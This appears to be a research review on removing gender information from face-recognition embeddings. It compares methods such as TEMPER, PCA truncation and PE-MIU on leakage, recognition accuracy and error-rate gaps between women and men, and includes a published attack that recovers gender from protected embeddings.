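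People and algorithms can readily tell gender from the images of the eye region used in iris recognition. But unlike face recognition, matching based on iris codes does not use gender features, according to *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*. A biometric system can therefore identify people without scoring those of the same gender as more alike. A classifier might still be able to read gender from the stored iris codes.

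### Recovering gender from look-alikes

Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues turned the similarity between people of the same gender into an attack, described in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*. The attacker needs a stolen embedding, the ability to run the protection method, and a modest collection of face photos with gender labels. The attack has four steps:

1. Choose one photo per person, with about equal numbers of women and men.
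2. Apply the protection method to these photos.
3. Compare the stolen embedding with all of them, using the system's own similarity score.
4. Take a vote among the highest scores, or compare the average of the highest scores for women with that for men.

The attacker's collection did not need to include the person under attack. Osorio-Roig and colleagues always took the attacker's photos and the attacked photos from different databases, and they dropped combinations in which they found the same people. The attack therefore relies on similar-looking strangers and also threatens the weaker goal.

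They tested the attack on two methods, neither adversarial. PFRNet splits an embedding into a part for identity and a part for gender, while PE-MIU cuts the embedding into blocks and shuffles them. For each combination of databases, the table compares the most successful variant of the attack with the best of four ordinary classifiers trained on the same labelled photos.

| Method | Attacker's photos | Attacked photos | Best classifier | Attack |
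|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 63.2% | 82.2% |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 86.0% | 72.9% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 64.1% | 90.8% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | ColorFERET | 70.9% | 87.4% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 63.1% | 89.0% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | ColorFERET | 62.1% | 83.3% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFERET | LFW | 57.6% | 94.4% |
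| PE-MIU | ColorFERET | Adience | 59.2% | 89.7% |

With a fixed number of top scores, the best average was 79.5% for PFRNet and 89.0% for PE-MIU. Using only the most similar photo gave 74.9% and 85.2%. At the threshold for a false match rate of 0.1%, the system would have accepted the attacker's best match as the same person for at least 99% of the attacked embeddings.

The attack's advantage over an ordinary classifier is largest against PE-MIU. Shuffling the blocks defeats a classifier that relies on each number being in a fixed position, but the system has to realign the blocks to compare two faces, and the attack uses that comparison. The advantage is smaller against PFRNet, and the ordinary classifier did better when the attacker's photos came from CelebA. Osorio-Roig and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker result with CelebA to an overlap between those photos and PFRNet's training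 data, because PFRNet may have hidden gender more effectively for people it was trained on. But the classifier had its best result when trained on the same photos, which fits poorly with that explanation.

The results do not show how well the attack would work on adversarially trained embeddings. Öztürk and colleagues include a similar attacker, which votes among the 1, 11 or 51 most similar labelled embeddings. Against one variant of TEMPER with a nonlinear encoder, this attacker reached 64.3%, while a neural network reached 50.0%. Look-alikes do not always reveal gender, since the standard version of TEMPER kept even the strongest attacker near 50% in some settings. Those settings also reduced recognition accuracy.

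Encryption avoids the conflict between preserving identity and removing gender by making the whole embedding unreadable. With homomorphic encryption, a system can compare embeddings while they remain encrypted. Osorio-Roig and colleagues note that an attacker without the private key cannot obtain the similarity scores the attack needs. If the key leaks, the attacker can decrypt the original embeddings and read gender from them directly.

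### A task in which gender is incidental

Removing gender information can reduce accuracy less when the correct label is less predictive of gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained one network to recognise objects in photos from COCO and another to recognise actions, such as cooking, in photos from imSitu. All the photos showed people. They first trained each network on its task, then trained an adversary to predict gender from the network's last convolutional layer, and finally trained both together with the sign-reversed loss. Each batch contained equal numbers of photos of women and men.

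The performance measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the network finds. A new neural network, the attacker, then predicted gender from the first network's object or action scores. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Task | F1 before | F1 after | Attacker before | Attacker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (COCO) | 53.8 | 52.5 | 70.5% | 64.9% |
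| Actions (imSitu) | 40.1 | 37.9 | 76.9% | 62.7% |

The loss was 1.2 points for objects and 2.3 for actions, although a good deal of gender information remained. Some of that information comes from the tasks, because women and men appear with different objects and actions in these photos. An attacker given the true labels instead of the network's scores predicted gender with 67.7% accuracy for objects and 68.3% for actions. In face recognition, the true label is the person's identity, which determines gender completely.

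Many visual signs of gender are also unnecessary for recognising objects. When Wang and colleagues blacked out everyone in the COCO photos with rectangular boxes, the network still reached an F1 of 41.8, and an attacker predicting gender from the network's final scores was 64.0% accurate. Adversarial training removed almost as much gender information, with an F1 more than 10 points higher. The network's internal representation may reveal more about gender than its final scores do.

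## How much recognition accuracy is lost for a given reduction in leakage

Removing most of the readable gender information reduces recognition accuracy only a little, but accuracy drops a lot when the last of it is removed. Öztürk and colleagues compared TEMPER with ten earlier post-hoc methods on the same ArcFace embeddings. TEMPER lowered leakage from 96% to at most 60% while reducing TMR by 3.4 points at an FMR of $10^{-3}$. Lowering leakage further, to nearly 50% (the level of guessing), reduced TMR by another 11.8 points.

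### A trade-off curve without gender labels

The simplest way to trade recognition accuracy for lower leakage is to truncate the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no gender labels. PCA finds the direction along which the training embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. An embedding is fully described by its positions along 512 such directions, and truncation keeps only the positions along the leading ones.

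The table gives the results on IJB-C. Leakage is the balanced accuracy of the strongest of four types of attacker, trained on VGGFace2 and tested on people who were not in the training data.

| Numbers kept | Leakage | TMR at FMR $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (untreated) | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| 128 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| 62 | 80.5% | 94.9% |
| 42 | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| 22 | 58.4% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 51.9% | 5.1% |

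Plotting TMR against leakage for these rows gives a trade-off curve. If a method has many settings, the curve leaves out any setting for which another has a higher TMR with no more leakage, or less leakage with at least as high a TMR.

Comparing methods in any other way can mislead. Multi-IVE also works on principal components, but it uses gender labels to decide which ones to delete. With 128 components left, its leakage is 75.2% and its TMR is 90.2%. PCA truncation to 42 numbers is better on both counts, with 70.7% leakage and a TMR of 92.0%. Comparing Multi-IVE only with truncation to 128 numbers would hide this, because Multi-IVE's leakage is 18 points lower and its TMR only 7 points lower.

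Truncation works because a shorter embedding holds less information of every kind. Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024) point out in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* that an embedding cannot reveal more about any attribute than about the original data as a whole. The number of dimensions kept matters more than which ones. Compared with PCA truncation, keeping the same number of randomly chosen dimensions lowered TMR by at most 6 points and changed leakage by at most 5 points.

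PCA truncation and random selection therefore serve as controls. A method that uses gender labels has to retain a higher TMR than they do at the same leakage, but several do not. Between 54.6% and 91.0% leakage, the controls retain a higher TMR than every setting of PASS, Multi-IVE and two other earlier methods, except three settings of one of them.

### Why the false match rate has to be strict

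A lenient FMR hides much of the damage to recognition. DVPF, the method that Razeghi and colleagues propose, shows how much. It turns an embedding $X$ into a noisy code $Z$ and trains the encoder to maximise

$$I(X;Z) - \alpha\, I(G;Z)$$

where $G$ is gender and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. The code should keep as much as possible of the original embedding and as little as possible about gender. Since neither quantity can be calculated exactly, training uses approximations. In the comparison, the transformed embedding was a reconstruction from the noisy code.

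The public code for DVPF differs from the published description, so Öztürk and colleagues ran both versions. With the published version and $\alpha = 10$, the TMR was 89.9% at an FMR of $10^{-1}$ but only 51.5% at $10^{-3}$, and leakage was still 80.1%. Results at a lenient threshold can therefore hide poor accuracy at a practical one.

Razeghi and colleagues reported DVPF's TMR on IJB-C only at an FMR of $10^{-1}$. With $\alpha = 10$, it was 63.0% after training on the face dataset Morph and 61.1% after training on FairFace. The attacker's gender accuracy on Morph was 84.8%, about the same as always guessing the majority gender, which makes up about 84.6% of the labels. The new runs did not reproduce these TMRs, though they used different training data. At the same $\alpha$ and FMR, the published version reached 89.9% and the public code 48.3%.

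Accuracy on LFW is also a lenient measure. With leakage near chance, TEMPER classified 97.2% of LFW pairs correctly, compared with 99.8% for untreated embeddings, but its TMR on IJB-C at an FMR of $10^{-3}$ fell by about 15 points.

### Representation collapse

Representation collapse also lowers leakage, but only because it makes all embeddings nearly identical. This happened with DVPF's public code at $\alpha = 100$. The average cosine similarity was 0.995 both for photos of the same person and for photos of different people. Leakage was 50.5%, which on its own would suggest nearly perfect removal, but the TMR at $10^{-3}$ was below 0.1%.

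| Setting | Same person | Different people | Equal error rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.744 | 0.003 | 1.4% | 96.0% |
| PFRNet, penalty weight 1 | 0.969 | 0.881 | 3.7% | 92.9% |
| DVPF (public code), $\alpha = 10$ | 0.894 | 0.839 | 31.1% | 52.1% |
| DVPF (public code), $\alpha = 100$ | 0.995 | 0.995 | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| TEMPER, 22 numbers, penalty weight 10 | 0.752 | 0.009 | 4.8% | 51.1% |

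High similarity between different people is harmless as long as photos of the same person are reliably more similar. For PFRNet at a weight of 1, the average similarities for same-person and different-person pairs are only 0.088 apart, but the scores vary so little around them (a standard deviation of about 0.02) that the system can still separate most pairs. For DVPF at $\alpha = 10$, the averages are 0.055 apart and the scores vary by more than that, so the TMR at $10^{-3}$ is only 8.2%, even though the embeddings have not fully collapsed.

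### How TEMPER works

After training, TEMPER consists of one linear map. It turns an original embedding $x$ into a shorter one and scales the result to length 1:

$$r = \frac{Wx + b}{\|Wx + b\|}$$

With an output of 42 numbers, $W$ and $b$ contain 21,546 weights in total. Training starts from the weights that perform PCA truncation.

Two further networks help during training and are then discarded. One computes a separate code of 32 numbers that is meant to hold gender. The other, a decoder, tries to reconstruct the original embedding from this code and the shortened embedding together. Gender information that the decoder needs can then sit in the separate code, which the system never stores. The linear map and the two networks minimise

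$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + 100\,L_{\text{rel}} + L_{\text{KL}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{ent}}$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, $L_{\text{KL}}$ limits how much information the two codes can hold, $L_{\text{rel}}$ is the similarity term for photos of the same person, and $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy penalty.

The adversary combines a linear classifier with a neural network. The software rescales each dimension of a batch of embeddings to the same average and spread before passing the batch to either one. Without this step, the linear map could lower the penalty by shrinking all embeddings into a small region, where the adversary would be less able to distinguish them. The gender information would remain, and an attacker could recover it by enlarging the differences.

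An operator chooses the length of the transformed embedding and the penalty weight $\lambda$. All other settings were the same in every run of the main comparison.

### What TEMPER loses

The next table gives TEMPER's highest TMR on IJB-C among all settings that stay within each leakage limit.

| Leakage | TMR at FMR $10^{-3}$ | TMR at FMR $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 96.0% (untreated) | 97.6% | 96.3% |
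| at most 70% | 95.2% | 92.9% |
| at most 60% | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| at most 55% | 92.1% | 87.4% |
| at most 52.5% | 82.4% | 71.0% |

With leakage limited to 55%, the system misses 7.9% of same-person pairs at an FMR of $10^{-3}$, compared with 2.4% before removal. With leakage limited to 52.5%, it misses 17.6% at the same FMR and 29% at the stricter FMR of $10^{-4}$. Öztürk and colleagues count leakage of up to 52.5% as near chance because the best of several attackers will usually score slightly above 50% by luck.

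The curve is so steep here that the 82.4% figure depends on exactly where the limit lies. A setting with 42 numbers and a penalty weight of 10 had a TMR of 88.2% and a leakage that rounds to 52.5%, so it presumably missed the limit by a few hundredths of a point. When the researchers repeated four settings with other random seeds, leakage varied by up to 0.8 points, so 82.4% and 88.2% are both reasonable estimates of the TMR that TEMPER retains when leakage is near chance.

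Attackers did somewhat better when they were trained on data closer to the test photos, using half the people in IJB-C for training and the other half for testing. With 42 numbers and a penalty weight of 30, gender leakage rose from 51.7% to 53.6%, just above the near-chance limit. With 22 numbers and a weight of 3, it stayed below the limit. Ethnicity removal did worse in the same kind of test on RFW. No tested setting stayed near chance, and in one, the attackers' balanced accuracy rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

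Recognition accuracy also fell more on RFW than on IJB-C. The setting with a TMR of 94.2% on IJB-C reached only 75.4% on RFW, where untreated embeddings reached 96.8%. IJB-C often combines several photos of a person into one embedding, which averages out some errors, while RFW compares single photos. The RFW threshold is based on few pairs, but a loss of 21 points is too large to dismiss. An operator who stores one photo per person will probably lose more accuracy than the IJB-C figures suggest.

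### Which parts of TEMPER do the work

Much of the reduction in leakage comes from shortening the embedding. With an embedding of 22 numbers and a penalty weight of 3, TEMPER reduces leakage by 43.8 points, to 52.2%. PCA truncation alone accounts for 37.6 of those points, or 86%.

The adversary is still needed to remove the rest of the leakage. Getting leakage below 52.5% by truncation alone would require keeping only four numbers, which gives a TMR of 5.1%. The benefit of adversarial training is clearest with 42 numbers, where truncation leaked 70.7% at a TMR of 92.0% and TEMPER leaked 54.5% at a TMR of 92.1%, a 16-point reduction with no measurable loss of recognition accuracy. With a larger recognition network and different training photos, 42 numbers leaked 65.6% after truncation and 53.7% after TEMPER.

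The penalty loses its effect when the embedding is long. With 128 numbers, raising the penalty weight from 3 to 300 lowered leakage from 72.0% to 58.0%. With 256 numbers, leakage was at least 95.5% at every weight, even 3,000. A longer embedding can probably encode gender in more ways than one adversary can detect, though the experiments did not test this. PASS also produces 256-number embeddings, which may be one reason so much gender information remained after it was applied.

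Starting from PCA matters because the penalty can destroy identity information before it removes gender information. A simpler model, without the similarity term or the memory of earlier embeddings, had a TMR of 93.2% and a leakage of 66.3% when trained from random starting weights with no penalty. With a penalty weight of 30, its TMR fell to 1.7% and its leakage rose to 71.8%. When the same model started from PCA, also with a weight of 30, its TMR was 77.4% and its leakage was 51.2%.

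The similarity term was the most useful addition to the loss. In a version without the decoder and the memory, it raised the TMR from 70.9% to 84.0% and lowered leakage from 53.6% to 52.4%. The decoder and the separate gender code changed leakage by less than one percentage point, but they made the result more reliable. Leakage stayed near chance for all three random seeds when they were included, compared with only one seed when they were not.

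Replacing the simpler model's linear map with a more flexible transform, a neural network that outputs 480 numbers, gave worse results. At a penalty weight of 3, the network had a TMR of 20.1% and a leakage of 61.8%. It differs from the linear map in both flexibility and output length, so either or both could have caused the failure.

### Rivals that use no adversary

Of the competing methods, FaRM and PE-MIU performed best when gender prediction was near chance, and neither trains against a gender classifier. The table gives the highest TMR on IJB-C at an FMR of $10^{-3}$, with the TMR at $10^{-4}$ in brackets. The last column gives the TMR on RFW at an FMR of $10^{-3}$ for the setting chosen at the 60% limit.

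| Method | IJB-C, leakage up to 52.5% | IJB-C, leakage up to 60% | RFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% (71.0%) | 94.2% (90.8%) | 75.4% |
| FaRM | 76.7% (64.2%) | 80.0% (69.0%) | 19.5% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% (56.8%) | 87.9% (85.2%) | 67.9% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% (6.0%) | 68.8% (51.5%) | 17.4% |
| DVPF (public code) | 8.2% (3.0%) | 32.7% (19.5%) | 0.9% |
| PCA truncation | 5.1% (0.7%) | 82.3% (71.3%) | 24.3% |

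FaRM, originally a method for text, trains a small network to spread embeddings as widely as possible, both overall and within each gender. If women's and men's embeddings both fill the whole space, they overlap and a classifier cannot separate them. FaRM needs no identity labels. After 30 rounds through the training data, its leakage was only 51.0%, with a TMR of 66.8%. It is weak at recognition from single photos, with a TMR of 19.5% on RFW even at the 60% limit.

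PE-MIU shuffles blocks of the embedding. Smaller blocks are harder to put back in order, but they also raise the similarity scores between different people, because the system can match almost any small block to a similar one when it realigns them. With blocks of four numbers, the average score between different people rose from 0.003 to 0.865.

PE-MIU is weak because it removes nothing from the embedding. The blocks are correlated in the same way for every face, so an attacker can learn these patterns from other people's unprotected embeddings and work out the original order. With blocks of 64 numbers, Öztürk and colleagues put more than 99.9% of the blocks back in place, and leakage rose to 95.6%, but they recovered few positions with blocks of 16 or fewer.

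Even for small blocks, the reported leakage may be an underestimate, because none of the attackers compares a stolen embedding with individual labelled ones after realigning their blocks. The look-alike attack by Osorio-Roig and colleagues does this, and it was highly successful against PE-MIU.

Multi-IVE trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict gender from the principal components, then deletes the component that contributes most to the prediction. It repeats this until it has deleted a chosen number of components. According to *ASPECD* (Rot, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024), this also removes identity information, because the same components carry both gender and identity.

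*Learning privacy enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (2020) proposed PFRNet to address this entanglement. PFRNet trains the identity part of the embedding so that each number has the same average and spread for women and men. This condition is weak because a neural network could still tell the genders apart by how the numbers vary together. For example, two numbers could rise together in women's embeddings and move in opposite directions in men's, even if each had the same average and spread for both genders. PFRNet leaked at least 92.9% at every setting that kept a TMR of 50% or more.

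ASPECD extends PFRNet to attributes with more than two categories. It replaces the gender part of an embedding with the average from the training data and converts the result back into the original embedding space. Protected embeddings can then be compared with unprotected ones, so each user can choose which attributes to hide. The comparison did not include ASPECD.

LEACE, which uses a single calculation to remove only the gender information a linear classifier can detect, did not reduce recognition accuracy but gave almost no protection. The TMR was still 97.6%. Logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network predicted it with 96.0% accuracy.

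### Who ran the comparison

Öztürk and colleagues developed TEMPER and also ran all the rival methods, so its lead needs confirmation from another group. They had to rebuild PFRNet and SensitiveNets from their published descriptions. They also chose each method's best settings on the test data, which favours methods with more settings, and TEMPER had 35 for gender while PE-MIU had five. One of TEMPER's developers, Sébastien Marcel, is also an author of DVPF.

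Some of their checks make a large bias less likely. They trained DVPF for its original 50 rounds as well as the 10 used in the main comparison, and neither schedule was better on both leakage and TMR. They also resampled the people in IJB-C 1,000 times, and TEMPER's lead over the runner-up held at the 95% level for every leakage limit. This rules out luck in the choice of test people, but it cannot show whether a rival method would have done better if someone else had tuned it.

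Groß and colleagues found that two rival methods, PFRNet and PE-MIU, still left gender easy to infer. Their own method stores no embeddings. It trains a small neural network for each enrolled person to decide whether a new photo shows that person. Attackers who saw only these decisions predicted gender with about 50% balanced accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues found substantial leakage after compressing embeddings, adding noise to them or applying a template protection scheme, but none when the embeddings stayed encrypted.

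The comparison did not include two other methods from 2025. Face-CPFNet retrains the recognition network, so it cannot process embeddings that are already stored. *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2025) combines gender removal with cancelable biometrics, which transforms embeddings so that a thief can neither reverse them nor link them across databases. The paper adds gender removal because cancelable schemes often leave gender readable.

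Khan and colleagues tested removal outside face recognition, on embeddings of how people walk. An adversarial encoder-decoder lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 70.4% to 62.0%, while HSIC, a penalty that measures statistical dependence directly, without an adversary, lowered it to 58.0%. On one set of eye-movement recordings, three of the four methods they tried lowered both leakage and the equal error rate. Removal therefore does not always reduce recognition accuracy, at least by that measure, which is far more lenient than the TMR at an FMR of $10^{-3}$.

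## Whether removing gender information makes recognition more equal for women and men

Removing gender information can bring the false match rates of women and men close together, but does not reliably close the gap in missed matches. When Öztürk and colleagues tested TEMPER at one common threshold, the system still missed more same-person pairs for women than for men, and it missed more for both than before. Part of the explanation is that much of this gap comes from hairstyles and makeup, which alter the photo before the network computes an embedding.

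### The hypothesis and its first evidence

Dhar and colleagues hypothesise that making gender harder to read from embeddings will reduce the accuracy gap between women and men. Their first evidence was a comparison of two face recognition networks, ArcFace and Crystalface. Gender was harder to read from ArcFace's embeddings, and ArcFace had the smaller gap at three of four false match rates (FMRs).

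Comparing only two networks gives very little evidence about whether readable gender causes the gap. Even if it had nothing to do with the gap, the network with less readable gender would also have the smaller gap about half the time. ArcFace was also more accurate than Crystalface for both genders at all four FMRs, which alone could explain its smaller gap, since gaps tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

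Changing the amount of gender information within one network is a better test, and the results are mixed. AGENDA usually narrowed the accuracy gap between women and men, but mostly because accuracy fell more for men than for women. The fixed-answer penalty narrowed or widened the gap depending on which gender the penalty acted on.

### Fair features and fair decisions

Cherepanova and colleagues argue that decisions based on features without gender information are not necessarily fair. With equal numbers of women and men, a classifier that uses such features must assign each label to both at the same rate, because otherwise its labels would reveal gender information. For example, if it assigned a label to 30% of men and 20% of women, someone could guess "man" whenever the label appears and "woman" whenever it does not. The guess would be right for 30% of men and 80% of women, a balanced accuracy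 of 55%, so the features would contain gender information.

A classifier that assigns a label equally often to women and men makes unequal errors when the true rates differ. For example, if a disease affects 20% of men and 10% of women, a classifier might report it in 15% of each. Even at its best, this classifier misses a quarter of the men who are ill but none of the women, and raises false alarms only for women. Its error rates could be equal for both genders only if it were no better than guessing.

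When a system identifies individuals, each label belongs to one person, either a woman or a man. A system that assigns each label to women and men at the same rate must therefore make many errors, but the equal rates don't determine whether women or men are misidentified more often.

Embeddings that contain no gender information can produce equal or unequal accuracy for women and men. One example is the code that gives each man the same embedding as one woman. If the system chooses at random between the two people, it correctly identifies half of the photos of each gender. If it always chooses the man, it identifies every man and no woman, even though the embeddings are the same.

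### Why false matches even out and missed matches do not

In verification, the system labels a pair of photos "same person" or "different people". Both labels are used for women and men, so the argument about equal rates applies again, but only to pairs that show different people.

If women's and men's embeddings follow the same distribution, two randomly chosen women are as likely to have similar embeddings as two randomly chosen men, so a common threshold gives both genders the same FMR. The rate at which two photos of the same person fail to match can still differ between genders, because the distribution of single embeddings does not determine how far apart one person's photos lie.

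A system can recognize women and men unequally even when a single embedding reveals nothing about gender. In a simple example, each embedding is a point on a circle, people's positions are random regardless of gender, and the system accepts two photos if they lie within 15 degrees of each other. Photos of two different people then match with a probability of 1 in 12, whatever their genders. But if two photos of the same man always lie 10 degrees apart and two photos of the same woman always lie 20 degrees apart, the system accepts every same-person pair for men and rejects every one for women.

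Öztürk and colleagues measured both kinds of error on IJB-C, using a single threshold that gave an overall FMR of about 1 in 1,000. Operational systems also typically use one threshold for all demographic groups, according to *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023). The TEMPER setting had embeddings of 62 numbers, a penalty weight of 3 and a leakage of 57.0%. In the table, the accuracy gap is the difference between the two false non-match rates.

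| Embeddings | False matches per 1,000 pairs, women / men | False non-match rate, women / men | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 2.7 / 1.5 | 3.2% / 1.7% | 1.5 |
| TEMPER | 0.97 / 0.89 | 7.8% / 4.5% | 3.3 |
| PCA truncation, 22 numbers | 0.94 / 0.90 | 21.2% / 16.3% | 4.9 |

They summarised the inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. For two groups with error rates $a$ and $b$, it simplifies to

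$$G = \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

TEMPER reduced the index for false matches from 0.29 to 0.04, but the index for false non-matches fell only from 0.31 to 0.27. The difference between women's and men's false non-match rates more than doubled, from 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, but the index still fell because both rates had risen.

PCA truncation also evened out the false match rates between women and men, although it uses no gender labels. Adversarial training is therefore not necessary to even out these rates, but TEMPER, which uses it, missed far fewer same-person pairs than truncation did.

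Some of the false matches moved to mixed pairs, meaning pairs of a woman and a man. Dhar and colleagues counted 6.4 million pairs of men and 2.1 million pairs of women in the IJB-C protocol. If the protocol paired people regardless of gender, about 46% of all pairs were mixed. Given this share and the overall FMR, mixed pairs had an estimated 0.3 false matches per 1,000 at most before removal and 0.8 to 1.3 after it. The untreated system had used gender to reject such pairs, and TEMPER largely removed that information.

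### Comparing several removal methods

The two kinds of error behave differently under other methods. The next table gives results by Öztürk and colleagues on IJB-C at a more lenient FMR of $10^{-2}$, ordered by leakage.

| Method | Leakage | False non-match rate | Gini index, false matches | Gini index, false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 96.0% | 1.5% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| SensitiveNets | 94.7% | 2.7% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
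| PFRNet | 92.9% | 6.0% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| PASS | 91.0% | 14.1% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| DVPF (published version) | 80.1% | 28.8% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| TEMPER | 57.0% | 3.6% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Multi-IVE | 56.6% | 16.7% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| DVPF (public code) | 56.0% | 50.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PE-MIU | 54.9% | 9.1% | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| FaRM | 53.3% | 11.2% | 0.03 | 0.16 |

False match rates were nearly equal for women and men with all five methods that had leakage below 60%. With the four methods that had leakage of 80% or more, the rates were less equal than without removal. With the published version of DVPF, men had more false matches than women. The results for false matches therefore give some support to the hypothesis that readable gender contributes to unequal treatment.

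The index for false non-matches varies instead with the overall number of misses. It is lowest for the public code of DVPF, which missed half the same-person pairs. PASS has an index of 0.15 even though gender could still be predicted with 91% accuracy. A system that missed every same-person pair would have an index of zero, so a low value can mean that recognition is poor for everyone.

Even the result for false matches depends on the test photos. On RFW, women and men had similar false match rates before removal. At an FMR of $10^{-2}$, TEMPER raised the Gini index from 0.05 to 0.10 and the share of missed pairs from 1.2% to 12.3%.

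### What causes the gap

In most tests, face recognition produces more false matches and more false non-matches for women than for men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports this pattern for ArcFace in Caucasian, African American and Asian groups. In each group, ArcFace gave higher similarity scores to photos of two different women than to photos of two different men, and lower scores to photos of the same woman than to photos of the same man. A large 2019 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found higher false match rates for women across many algorithms and datasets. False non-match rates were often higher for women too, with exceptions. NIST did not investigate the causes.

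In *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, Albiero and Bowyer (2020) presented what they describe as the first experiments to explain the gap. They found that hairstyles cover more of women's faces and that women's faces differ less from one another. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) extended the work to makeup, a commercial system and a dataset of Asian celebrities.

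The main dataset was MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photos with similar lighting, pose and resolution. The gap between women and men appeared there too, so differences in these conditions cannot be its only cause. Such differences may matter more in photos from the web.

To test the effect of visible face area, Albiero and colleagues used software to mark which pixels showed the face. In every photo, they blacked out the outer region where fewer than 10% of women's photos showed any face. Then they matched each woman's photo with the man's photo whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. This left 4,730 photos of each gender for Caucasians and 12,383 of each for African Americans.

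On these photos, women's false non-match rate was equal to men's or slightly lower. The recognition networks had not changed, so the earlier gap had come largely from the test photos. On the Asian celebrity photos, the gap narrowed but did not close. Balancing the number of photos with makeup further lowered Caucasian women's false non-match rate and further narrowed the gap on the celebrity photos.

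Women's false match rate on MORPH stayed higher than men's even after this matching. To find out why, Albiero and colleagues took one photo per person and merged the most similar embeddings into clusters step by step. Women's embeddings merged at shorter distances than men's, most clearly in the group with the largest difference in false match rates. The researchers suggest that women's faces are more alike because they are smaller on average and differ in shape from men's, but they did not test this explanation directly.

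Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, also point to facial hair. Beards and moustaches make men look less alike, which lowers the similarity scores between them. When they balanced the test photos for how hair covers the face, the overall gap largely disappeared in two recognition systems, for both Caucasians and African Americans. Hair may therefore account for some of the difference in false matches that the earlier study attributed to face shape.

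There is only weak evidence for the popular explanation that face recognition is less accurate for women because training data contains too few of them. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* compared five training sets, ranging from only women to only men. Accuracy still differed between women and men when the training set had equal numbers of each. A set with 75% women came closest to equal accuracy, but it generally did not give the highest accuracy for either gender. In the CelebA experiment by Cherepanova and colleagues, recognition was less accurate for women even though they were the majority.

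### Which of these causes removal could affect

Transforming embeddings after the network has produced them cannot restore parts of a face that hair hid in the photo. Retraining the whole network could make it better at recognizing partly covered faces, as Albiero and colleagues propose, but a gender penalty does not train it to do this.

The penalty's effect on makeup is less clear. If an adversary uses traces of makeup to recognise gender, the penalty will suppress them, which could bring photos of the same woman with and without makeup closer together. But women's false non-match rate rose by 4.6 points with TEMPER, so other losses outweighed any such benefit.

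Removing gender information might also improve recognition of photos that look atypical for a person's gender. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, compared photos of different people of the same gender and found that similarity was lowest when a gender classifier was right about one photo and wrong about the other. Albiero and colleagues also reported that photos with a wrong gender prediction were more often part of a missed match. A recognition network might rate two photos of the same woman as less similar if she looks more typically female in one of them, and removing gender information could reduce this effect. No experiment covered here has tested this.

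Of the causes of unequal accuracy between women and men, removing gender information can most directly affect the similarity between women's faces. Two women can have similar embeddings partly because both contain features common to women. Suppressing these features makes the embeddings less similar but adds no information that distinguishes the two women.

*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* took the similarity scores of five commercial face recognition systems and removed the components that grouped people by gender and race. The scores for two strangers from the same group then moved closer to those for two strangers from different groups. But the scores for same-person and different-person pairs also moved closer together, which makes recognition harder.

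Removal does not change the proportion of women and men in the training data, which developers can adjust without any gender penalty.

### Equality through lower accuracy

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to "levelling down", which means reaching equality by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They are concerned with losses that do nothing to help the disadvantaged group, and they argue that such losses harm people needlessly and defeat the purpose of fairness research, which is to help people whom a system serves badly. If fairness is measured only by the difference between groups, these losses count as much as real improvements.

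They propose setting a minimum level of performance for each group instead. If a system had to recognise at least 95% of same-person pairs for each gender, the untreated embeddings in the IJB-C test would pass at an FMR of $10^{-3}$, with a TMR of 96.8% for women and 98.3% for men. TEMPER would pass for men, at 95.5%, but fail for women, at 92.2%. It increased missed matches for both groups and did not make their rates equal.

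Making recognition more equal for women and men can also lower accuracy more for some ethnic groups than for others. Cherepanova and colleagues used a different method, a larger training margin for women, and found that it lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 points for Indian faces. Öztürk and colleagues report errors by ethnicity only for embeddings from which they had removed ethnicity, so it is unknown how removing gender affects errors for different ethnic groups.

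One reply to the objection is that false matches can matter more than missed ones. A traveller whom an automatic gate fails to recognise can show a passport to an officer, whereas a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* mentions a false fingerprint match that led to the wrongful jailing of a lawyer in Oregon. It is unfair if one gender bears more of this risk, and TEMPER lowered the false match rate within both genders.

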